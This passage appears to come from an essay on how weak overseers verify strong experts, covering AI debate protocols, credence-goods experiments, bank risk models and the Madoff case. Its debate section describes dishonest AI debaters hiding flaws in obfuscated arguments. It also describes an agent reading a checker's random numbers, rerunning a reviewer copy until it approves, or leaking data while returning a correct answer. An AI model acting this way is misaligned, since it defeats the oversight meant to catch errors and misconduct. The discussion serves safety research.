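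Adi Shamir used this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the solution takes exponentially long. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to connect opposite sides.

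The theorem means that a verifier with very limited computing power can check the answer to any of these problems with a negligible chance of error, even if a vastly stronger prover is trying to deceive her. However, it doesn't guarantee that any real prover is strong enough to answer her questions. She must also state the problem in exact mathematical terms, and a patient who wants to know whether she needs surgery can't do that.

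### Judging between rival experts

When a question is too vague for a formal proof, an overseer can ask experts who disagree to debate it, as Weber's rulers did with their councils of specialists. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works. In its model, interested parties try to influence a decision-maker by giving her verifiable information, which they can withhold but can't forge.

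A decision-maker who knows what evidence could exist and what the parties want may not need them to compete. If a surgeon won't disclose his complication rate, she can assume that it is as bad as it could be, which gives every surgeon with a better rate a reason to disclose it. A less sophisticated or less informed decision-maker doesn't know what is missing, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough to protect her. One exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, in which case competition can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, saying that all the relevant information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

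Rivalry alone is a weaker condition, and Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which it backfires. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either reveal exactly which patients its drug helps or reveal nothing. If both reveal, each sells to 34% of patients, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies formed a cartel, they would both reveal everything, because that maximizes their combined sales.

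The problem goes away if each company can also publish evidence about the other's drug, because each would then gain by exposing its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone could reveal anything that all of them could reveal together. This is a reason for an overseer to give each expert full access to the other's work. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) includes a further result: if disclosing evidence is costly, one party's disclosures can discourage another's, and a decision-maker may be worse off with more advisers.

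Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the listener can process everything she hears without effort, so no party can drown out another's evidence with useless messages. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a weak overseer.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win a debate in which they argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The systems narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller questions until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle.

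*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it and claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer objects to one step, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code). The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up which version the live system runs without understanding the rest of the code.

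The game of Hex illustrates the theory behind this. Working out who can force a win from a given position may take an astronomical number of steps. But if two perfect players play on from that position, whoever could force a win will win, and a spectator only needs to look at the final board. *AI safety via debate* showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but a debate judge doesn't have to do any algebra.

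Irving and his co-authors were careful about how much this established. Their only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits, and they called debate in natural language a proposal. They also warned that the training process could be unsafe even if it would eventually produce well-behaved debaters. (Later experiments have tested debate with AI judges.)

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules in response. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which would help. The remedy was cross-examination, which works particularly well with AI because software is easy to copy. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent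 can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't tailor its answer. With perfect debaters, cross-examination extends debate from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose written-out proofs would be exponentially long.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They named this the obfuscated-arguments problem and found no remedy for it.

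Their simplest example is the number RSA-2048, the product of two huge primes. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors and points to a quick test that detects such numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none. He picks some number X and claims that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are, and nobody can work that out in a reasonable time. If she picks one at random, he splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each part. She can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and he can say the same about the proof that her test works.

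Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following her proof. Their physics examples are more worrying. They believed that for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could construct an argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. He supports the wrong answer with a subclaim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, supports that subclaim with another, and so on. After enough steps, he is either defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that he can easily argue for anything.

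If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one random step has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with 100% for an honest argument of the same length. To tell the two apart, she would have to check a large share of the steps, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Honest arguments also caused problems. Barnes and Christiano expanded some of them and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final point to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable. An expert's confidence often rests on long experience, and an argument that a layperson can follow may look nothing like the expert's reasons for believing the conclusion.

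The evidence is a set of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise with trained AI debaters, but it does show that the theory's assumption of perfect debaters hides a serious difficulty. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

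### Making the prover find the error

One way around the problem is to avoid the narrowing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. In the software example, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

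Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, still narrows the debate to smaller claims but changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns more the further off Bob is, but only if she correctly predicted the direction of his error.

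Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 10 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the false one. Here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't find the false subclaim either.

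Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on every part of her argument. To prevent this, her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an argument as ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing.

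They illustrate stability with a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that that many are wrong is at most 4%, however the errors cluster, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

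The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds of narrowing. If Alice can break the problem down stably and answer every subclaim correctly, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy that Alice adopts, some strategy for Bob keeps her average earnings down to:

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by using more computation. Apart from this margin, Alice earns in proportion to how often she is right. The second part of the theorem doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can't help a dishonest Alice. But it can stop an honest Alice from winning, even if both debaters know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to software that checks formal proofs.

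Stability also determines how quickly the debaters can learn. If ordinary recursive debate has 10 subclaims in each of 5 rounds and Bob picks among them at random, trainers would have to run about 100,000 debates to see him catch a single flaw. With prover-estimator debate and a ρ of 4, they would have to run roughly 1,000 (ignoring constant factors). If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 10 and prover-estimator debate loses this advantage.

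The theorem concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure in the proof requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can use it to build him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that training would find such a strategy. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for 2 subclaims and more than a billion for 10, although Bob may need less computation in practice.

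The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition.

### What a correct result leaves unchecked

All these methods check a specific claim, and the overseer has to know which claim she wants checked. The claim may be exact, such as "C is the product of A and B", or vague, such as "this operation was in the patient's interest". Debate handles vague claims better than formal proofs do, but it relies on human judgment at the end, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in that judgment among the problems they haven't solved. The overseer also needs her own copy of the question, because a worker who supplies A and B along with C can change them to fit his answer.

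The checker must also keep her random choices hidden until the worker has committed to his answer. This is harder when the worker is an AI agent on the same computer system, because it may be able to read the random numbers the checker is about to use. A reviewer that always responds to the same work in the same way has no random choices to hide, so an agent that can run a copy of that reviewer can keep revising its work until the copy approves.

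Finally, a proof that a result is correct doesn't show that the agent did nothing else. An agent that multiplies two confidential matrices can return the correct product and also send the matrices to an outsider, and the product will still pass Freivalds' test. To rule that out, the overseer would need a complete record of the agent's actions and the ability to interpret it, and reading such a record has its own limits. Alternatively, she can run the agent where it can only return an answer. This works for matrix products, but an agent this restricted can't do most of the jobs that companies want agents for, such as changing live software or sending emails.

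## What protects a client who cannot judge the expert's work?

The results of most services are harder to check than a matrix product. If a dentist says that a tooth needs a filling and fills it, and the tooth gives no trouble, the patient still can't tell whether it needed the filling. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term credence goods for services like this, where the buyer relies on the seller to tell her what she needs and often can't judge even afterwards whether the seller was right. They were extending Phillip Nelson's distinction between goods that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as clothes, and goods whose quality she discovers by using them, such as wine.

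### Three ways to cheat

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways an expert can cheat a client. A mechanic, for example, can replace more parts than the car needs (overtreatment), do too little to fix it (undertreatment), or do the right repair and bill for work he didn't do (overcharging). The owner can usually notice undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run properly. After overtreatment or overcharging, she has a working car and a large bill, just as she would after an honest major repair.

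Overtreatment wastes parts and labour, and in medicine it can injure the patient. Overcharging only moves money from the client to the expert, but clients who fear it may stop buying services they need.

### Liability and verifiability

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the scattered theory on these markets into one model. In its basic version, all clients are alike, and a client who consults an expert has to accept the treatment. Either of two conditions is then enough for clients to get the right treatment. The first is liability, which rules out undertreatment because the expert must provide a treatment that solves the problem. The second is verifiability, which rules out overcharging because the client can see which treatment she received, though not whether she needed it. In the model, under either condition, experts set prices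 that leave them no incentive to provide the wrong treatment.

In the 2011 experiment, a client is equally likely to have a major or a minor problem. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only minor problems, while the major treatment costs him 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the client, and client and expert each get 1.6 if they don't trade. The expert sets his prices in whole numbers.

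If the expert is liable but the client can't see what he does, he will bill everyone for the major treatment. He has no reason to give it to a client with a minor problem, since that would cost him 4 more and earn him nothing extra. Every client therefore gets the right treatment for what is in effect a flat fee. The expert can charge 8, which leaves the client with 2. He lies to half of his clients, but they expect this and still gain from seeing him.

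If the client can see the treatment but the expert isn't liable, he can charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one. He then makes a profit of 4 on either, so he has no reason to recommend the wrong one. The client can work this out from the price list if she knows his costs, even if she knows nothing else about the treatments.

Without either condition, the expert gives everyone the minor treatment and bills for the major one. This cures only half of his clients, so a visit is worth 5 on average, and nobody will pay more than 3. At that price he earns 1, which is less than he gets by not trading, so the market collapses.

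Verifiability gives the client access to what the expert did, but she still lacks the understanding to judge whether she needed it. With liability, she needs neither access nor understanding, as long as she can tell whether her problem has gone away and can prove it. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) explain in their survey *The Economics of Credence Goods* why both conditions are hard to meet in practice. A patient knows whether her headache has gone, but a court can't easily verify it. A repaired car may break down a few weeks later for an unrelated reason, or because its owner neglected it. Verifiability has similar problems, because a mechanic can show a client old parts from another car, and a patient can't check what is in an infusion.

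Even if both conditions hold, the result depends on the model's other assumptions. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) analyses a market in which a major repair may cost the expert a lot or a little. With liability alone, some major problems go unsolved. Adding verifiability leads experts to sometimes use major repairs for minor problems.

### Liability worked better than verifiability

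Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who played 16 rounds as buyers or sellers under various combinations of rules. When sellers were liable, buyers traded more than 80% of the time, and the market achieved more than 80% of the possible gains. Without liability, buyers traded about half the time, and the market achieved less than 20% of those gains. Verifiability had no significant effect on either figure.

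Verifiability, which lets buyers see which treatment they received, failed because the sellers set the prices and seldom made the two treatments equally profitable. Most chose prices that made the minor treatment more profitable, and the undertreatment rate was 60%, compared with 53% when buyers had neither protection. Seeing the treatment protects a client only if the prices give the seller no reason to cheat.

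When buyers could choose among several sellers, competition lowered prices and brought trade to its maximum, but sellers still often provided too little treatment unless they were liable. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Even with no protection for buyers, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round, and the market didn't collapse, although the theory had predicted it would.

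Liability still leaves an expert free to exaggerate. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) measured how often experts do this, in an experiment with 220 students at a French business school. In each of 24 rounds, an expert diagnosed a customer's problem, recommended a solution and named a price, which the customer could refuse. The basic solution cost the expert nothing but fixed only mild problems, while the multipurpose solution cost him 40 points and fixed severe ones too. Experts lost €5 if they used the basic solution on a severe problem, and they almost never did so.

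However, when experts diagnosed a mild problem, they claimed about two thirds of the time that it needed the multipurpose solution, and then usually applied the basic one. Only about 6% of experts never lied. The average price was 43 points when experts honestly recommended the basic solution, 64 when they falsely recommended the multipurpose one, and 70 when they recommended it truthfully.

Refusing was the customers' only defence. They were less likely to accept higher prices, which probably stopped experts from charging the full 100 points that a solution was worth. But they accepted nearly 80% of offers of the expensive multipurpose solution, about the same share as for the basic one, so lying was profitable. Raising the rate of diagnostic errors for mild problems from zero to 20% had no significant effect on lying. Vranceanu and colleagues had expected more lying, because customers would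 expect more offers of the multipurpose solution to be honest and would pay more for it.

### A patient who can call on a reviewer

In both experiments, the software enforced liability automatically. In real life, somebody has to find out that the expert cheated and make him pay. Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel (2020), in *Monitoring institutions in health care markets*, added this step to a similar game in which students played patients and physicians.

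The game uses the same treatment costs but fixes the prices. A major treatment costs the physician 6 and sells for 8, and a minor one costs 2 and sells for 3. An honest physician earns 2 on a major problem and 1 on a minor one. If he gives the minor treatment and charges for the major one, he earns 6 whichever problem the patient has. A cure is again worth 10 to the patient, but she loses 4 if she stays away, so she is better off seeing him even if she expects him to cheat.

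The patient sees only her own payoff. If it is 7, she has paid 3 for a cure and has no grounds for complaint. If it is negative, she knows the physician undertreated her. If it is 2, she has paid 8 for a cure and can't tell whether she had a major problem or he overcharged her for a minor one.

In one version, the patient can then request a review for a fee of 1. The reviewer knows what the problem was and what the physician did. If the physician cheated, he pays the fee and also pays her the difference between her payoff and what honest treatment would have given her; otherwise, she pays the fee. In other versions, a computer randomly picks cases to review, at a rate everyone knows.

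These rules determine how often reviews must happen to deter each kind of cheating. Undertreating a patient and charging her for the major treatment earns the physician an extra 4. If a review catches him, he pays 10 in compensation and the fee of 1, so the chance of a review has to be above 4/11, or about 36%, to deter him. Overcharging earns him an extra 5 and costs him 6 if a review catches him, so the chance has to be above 5/6, or about 83%. Both thresholds come from the deterrence condition for a monitor that never makes mistakes.

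The table compares the average gain from cheating, calculated from these figures, with how often physicians cheated when they had the opportunity.

| Reviews | Gain from undertreating | Undertreatment rate | Gain from overcharging | Overcharging rate | Patient's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 40% | 5.0 | 91% | −0.1 |
| Random, 10% | 2.9 | 41% | 4.4 | 84% | 0.8 |
| Random, 35% | 0.2 | 16% | 2.9 | 73% | 2.8 |
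| Random, 65% | −3.2 | 12% | 1.1 | 46% | 3.9 |
| At the patient's request | −7.0 | 9% | 0.3 | 62% | 4.2 |

Reviews at the patient's request and random reviews at a 65% rate significantly reduced both kinds of cheating, undertreatment and overcharging. Random reviews at a 35% rate reduced undertreatment just as well but had a weaker effect on overcharging. Random reviews at a 10% rate had no significant effect on either.

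The theory predicts that physicians will always cheat when it pays and never when it doesn't. The students playing physicians reacted more gradually. At a review rate of 35%, undertreating still paid, but only by 0.15 points, and most physicians didn't do it. Angerer and colleagues suggest that they may have disliked the risk. At a review rate of 65%, many also gave up overcharging, although it was still profitable on average.

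Patients used their right to a review sensibly. They requested one every time they made a loss, 79% of the time when their payoff was 2, and 7.5% of the time when it was 7. The 79% rate was slightly too low to make overcharging unprofitable, which may help explain why overcharging remained common. But the patients who complained got their money back, so patients' average payoff was close to the 4.5 they would have had with honest physicians and no fees. When patients had to decide on a review before seeing their payoff, physicians behaved no worse, but patients spent more on reviews of physicians who had done nothing wrong.

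In one version, participants weren't told that the review rate was 10%, and physicians behaved better for a while. They undertreated 22% of patients with major problems in the first eight rounds and 39% in the last eight. The median participant later recalled expecting a review rate of about 50% at the start and 11% by the end.

The 10% rate is realistic, since a German medical service that reviews hospital cases for health insurers checks roughly 5% to 15% of them. At that rate, undertreatment in the game would become unprofitable only if the total penalty for it rose from 11 to 40. Angerer and colleagues cite another experiment, by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in which 10% audits did reduce false reporting. Participants played doctors who could earn more by understating newborns' weights, and anyone caught lost everything except the fee for showing up. False reports fell from almost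 three quarters of decisions to about half.

### How good the reviewer has to be

The patient in this game knows very little about medicine, but she can call on a reviewer who knows everything relevant. The experiment therefore shows that a weak client can control an expert if she uses a strong reviewer often enough. It doesn't show that a weak reviewer would be enough. Real reviewers may not know the true diagnosis either, and often have to rely on what the physician wrote down.

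One version tested a less accurate reviewer, who caught 80% of the misconduct in the cases that patients asked to have reviewed. The undertreatment rate was 11% and the overcharging rate was 53%, neither significantly different from the version with a perfect reviewer. The theory predicts this for undertreatment, because 80% of a penalty of 11 is more than twice the gain. For overcharging, the expected penalty is at most 4.8 and the gain is 5, so the theory predicts that physicians would always overcharge. They didn't always overcharge, but they did it more often as the game went on, so a longer game might have shown a bigger difference.

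This reviewer at least never accused an honest physician. One that flagged 30% of undertreated cases but also 10% of properly treated ones would be much less useful. If each flag carried a penalty of 11 and every case were reviewed, undertreating would raise a physician's expected penalty by only 2.2, which is less than the 4 gained by doing it.

Raising the review fee from 1 to 3 didn't weaken the deterrent, partly because guilty physicians had to pay it. The higher fee did lower patients' average payoff, from 4.2 to 2.9. All these results come from students playing for money, and Angerer and colleagues caution that people may decide differently when somebody's health is at stake.

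### Seeming to know more

A client might also protect herself by understanding more, or by appearing to. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may be healthier, but Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a taxi experiment in Athens that avoids this problem. Researchers took 348 rides in groups of three, with each group travelling the same route at almost the same time. One passenger acted as a local, one said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and one said the same in English.

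Drivers took longer detours with both kinds of stranger than with locals. But they overcharged 23% of the English-speaking strangers and only 6% of the Greek-speaking ones, who could be expected to know the national fare rules even if they didn't know the streets. Drivers seem to have cheated passengers mainly about what they thought the passengers didn't know. Most drivers didn't overcharge, even with foreigners they would probably never see again.

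The most direct evidence from medicine comes from *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017). The researchers sent one man in his twenties, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay between two teeth, and it hadn't gone beyond the enamel. Four dentists who advised the researchers independently agreed that he shouldn't have a filling, and Swiss treatment guidelines supported them.

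Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they recommended filling 13 different teeth. Some may have made honest mistakes, although the advising dentists thought this was unlikely in this case. Less busy dentists were more likely to recommend fillings. Those who recommended them could offer an appointment after about 6 working days on average, compared with about 10 for the others.

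The patient also varied his apparent status. At half of the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. At the other half he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student on an internship. When he did not mention another opinion, dentists recommended fillings to the student in 17 of 45 visits (38%) and to the translator in 9 of 45 (20%). One would expect the reverse if dentists were simply looking for patients who could pay. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may treat patients of similar status to themselves more favourably. The samples are small, so the result needs replication.

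A patient who can't judge dentistry can still check whether the practice displays its price level. Swiss dentists must display it, but only 39% of those visited did. Those who did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend an unnecessary filling, after allowing for other differences. Dentists who follow one rule may be more likely to follow others, though displaying prices probably doesn't itself make them honest.

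### Second opinions

At half of his visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. This barely changed the share of dentists who recommended fillings, which was 27% when he mentioned the website and 29% when he didn't. When he mentioned it, the difference between the student and the banker disappeared, with 27% of dentists recommending fillings to each, but the fall for the student was not statistically significant.

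General medical knowledge can have a larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues cite experiments in China in which test patients with flu-like symptoms signalled that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. This cut the share who were prescribed antibiotics from 64% to 39%. That knowledge applies to anyone with flu, but only an expert can say whether a particular tooth needs a filling, and the dentist knew that the patient hadn't yet heard an expert's opinion.

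Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, in *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, found a stronger effect in the laboratory. Overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay to consult another expert. Making second opinions cheaper led clients to seek more of them but didn't reduce overtreatment further.

The two studies may differ because the first expert had more to lose in the laboratory. The experts there both diagnosed and treated, so a client who got a better diagnosis elsewhere could take her business there. The dentists on the website only gave advice. If they contradicted a dentist who had recommended a filling, he might lose a new patient, but he would face no penalty, and he could not have sold the filling without recommending it.

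## What happens when the inspector depends on the expert's own account?

A reviewer who investigates a dentist may have little evidence except the dentist's own notes. Bank supervisors, securities regulators and pollution boards often have the same problem on a larger scale. They have legal powers and trained staff, but much of what they know about a firm comes from the firm itself or from someone it pays.

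### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories with fixed risk weights. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount, so a company loan, with a weight of 100%, required €8 for every €100 lent. Riskier loans within a category earned more interest but required no extra capital, so banks had a reason to favour them.

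Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own risk models instead. The bank estimates the probability that each corporate borrower will default within a year. A formula turns this probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the risk-weighted loan, as before. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined how German banks used this freedom. The median default probability in its data was 0.38%, which gives a risk weight of 65% and requires about €5.20 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. The risk weight rises fastest at low default probabilities, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off a low estimate saves far more capital than taking it off a high one.

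Supervisors had plenty of power over this process. A bank couldn't use a model to set its capital until supervisors had approved it, and they approved only models that the bank had already used internally for three years. The bank also had to check each model every year and adjust it if defaults didn't match the predictions. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and their own staff produced the estimates.

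### Two estimates for the same firm

Approval took time, so banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages. Meanwhile, they reported default probabilities for loans under both the old and new systems, but these figures affected capital requirements only under the new one.

Behn and colleagues looked for firms that borrowed from two banks, where one bank's loan had moved to the new system and the other's had not yet moved. Both banks were estimating the same number, the probability that the firm would default, which doesn't depend on the size of a loan or the collateral behind it. Comparing the two estimates in the same year rules out differences between firms as an explanation. Further controls rule out some banks being more optimistic than others in a given year.

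The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. Correcting the median estimate by that much would raise the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

A comparison with actual defaults shows a larger problem. Between 2008 and 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new system, but 2.6% of these loans defaulted. For loans still waiting to move to the new system, the same banks reported 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Both groups went through the same recession, so the recession alone is unlikely to explain why the banks underestimated defaults only for loans under the new system.

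Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new system into four equal groups, according to the probability that the bank had reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the reported figure | Capital per €100, from reported figures | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
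| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If actual default rates had determined capital requirements, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The loans that looked safest account for €24.4 billion of this, because they made up the largest share of unsecured lending and because the formula's capital requirement rises fastest with default risk when that risk is low.

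This is a rough calculation from group averages. Sorting loans by the bank's estimate also exaggerates the gap in the first row, because loans whose risk the bank honestly underestimated tend to end up there. But honest overestimates should then have made the last group default less often than predicted, and it defaulted more often.

### Dishonesty, optimism or bad luck

Interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew about the extra risk. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans where the estimate affected capital and 7.9% on other loans, and they charged more on the first group even when lending to the same firm in the same year. Banks have good reason to get these rates right, since they lose money if they charge risky borrowers too little. Supervisors didn't see the rates. Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment data and company accounts, which they could do for only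 a small part of the sample.

The underestimates were also larger where banks had more to gain from them. Banks with little spare capital reported lower probabilities for the same firm in the same year than better-capitalised banks did. So did banks that earned most of their income from lending.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider several other explanations. One is a winner's curse: the bank with the most optimistic view of a firm is the most likely to win its business, so estimates for new loans would be too low even if every bank were honest. They can't rule this out, but a bank that believed a borrower was unusually safe would have little reason to charge it more interest.

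Another explanation is that the rules were too rigid, because banks had to keep using approved models even when they had better information. If so, the problem should shrink when banks have more discretion. But the mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was worse under an advanced version of the system that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves, although the data were too thin for a full statistical test. Banks might also have persuaded supervisors to approve their most optimistic models first, but that doesn't fit well with the finding that the bias came mainly from new loans. The models underestimated 2010 default rates by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it.

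By contrast, banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. A supervisor would probably have noticed such a cut. It is much harder to detect that a bank has left an unfavourable impression of a firm's management out of a new assessment.

It is unclear why supervisors didn't act. They may have tolerated low estimates to encourage lending, but their later speeches and reforms suggest they saw those estimates as a problem. They may instead have been too close to the banks or outmatched by them, and Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with either explanation.

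Detecting a biased model was very hard for statistical reasons alone. Suppose a model gives each of 500 firms an annual default probability of 0.38% when the truth is 0.54%. The supervisor should expect 1.9 defaults a year if the model is right and 2.7 if it is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate model, she would need about 20 years of data. She would need even more because defaults cluster in recessions. Supervisors reviewed hundreds of models one at a time, whereas Behn and colleagues could pool nearly 240,000 observations of loans under the new system.

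Comparing two banks' estimates for the same firm is much quicker than waiting for defaults. However, it revealed the bias only because one bank had nothing to gain from a low estimate. Once every portfolio has moved to the new system, all banks gain from low estimates, so their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

### The trades that nobody checked

The German supervisors faced a problem that was hard even for specialists. In Bernard Madoff's case, an outside record would have answered the main question.

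In December 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Bernard Madoff with running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing clients with money from new ones. The SEC had already carried out three examinations and two investigations connected with his business. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) is the official account of why they failed. According to its summary, quoted by the law blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009), there was no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff, and the SEC had received detailed and substantive complaints over the years.

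One of these complaints concerned an investment company that the SEC suspected of being a Ponzi scheme. According to the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation*, staff learned that the company placed all its investments through Madoff and claimed to have earned consistent returns for years without a loss, but they didn't find the fraud.

Recognising that such returns were implausible took some expertise. If an honest fund loses money in one month out of five, its chance of going five years without a losing month is less than two in a million. The arithmetic is easy, but an examiner first has to know how often the fund's strategy should lose money, which depends on how shares and options behave. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized* reports that some people at the SEC didn't understand how to analyse his figures.

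Checking whether Madoff's trades had happened would have taken very little expertise. US brokers hold most of their clients' shares through a central depository, which keeps its own record of what each broker has. An examiner could have asked the depository how many shares Madoff's firm held and compared the answer with what he told his clients. But Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures*, a post on an investment blog, points out that the SEC's inquiries didn't verify any of his trades. The records the SEC examined came largely from Madoff.

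Checking whether Madoff held the shares he claimed resembles Freivalds' test for a matrix product, because the checker doesn't need to know how the result was produced. Anyone who falsely claims to hold billions of dollars' worth of shares can't pass this check, though it wouldn't have shown whether Madoff's strategy was sound or whether he was treating clients fairly.

The SEC Office of Inspector General also criticised the agency for using inexperienced staff and for accepting Madoff's explanations when his answers contradicted one another. An examiner needs no special knowledge of finance to notice that two answers conflict, but a junior examiner questioning a former Nasdaq chairman may suspect that she has misunderstood him, which makes it harder to decide what to do. Inexperience may also explain why the staff didn't check with the depository, since someone who doesn't know how brokers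 hold shares won't think to ask it.

SEC staff received specific and credible allegations going back to at least 1999 but never recommended that the Commission act on them, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Program Improvements Needed Within the SEC's Division of Enforcement* (2009). The SEC had the legal power to demand almost any record, but it didn't use that power to get access, partly because its staff didn't understand what they needed. The Inspector General concluded that any of the five inquiries could have uncovered the fraud if the staff had conducted it properly, the Los Angeles Times reports.

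### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

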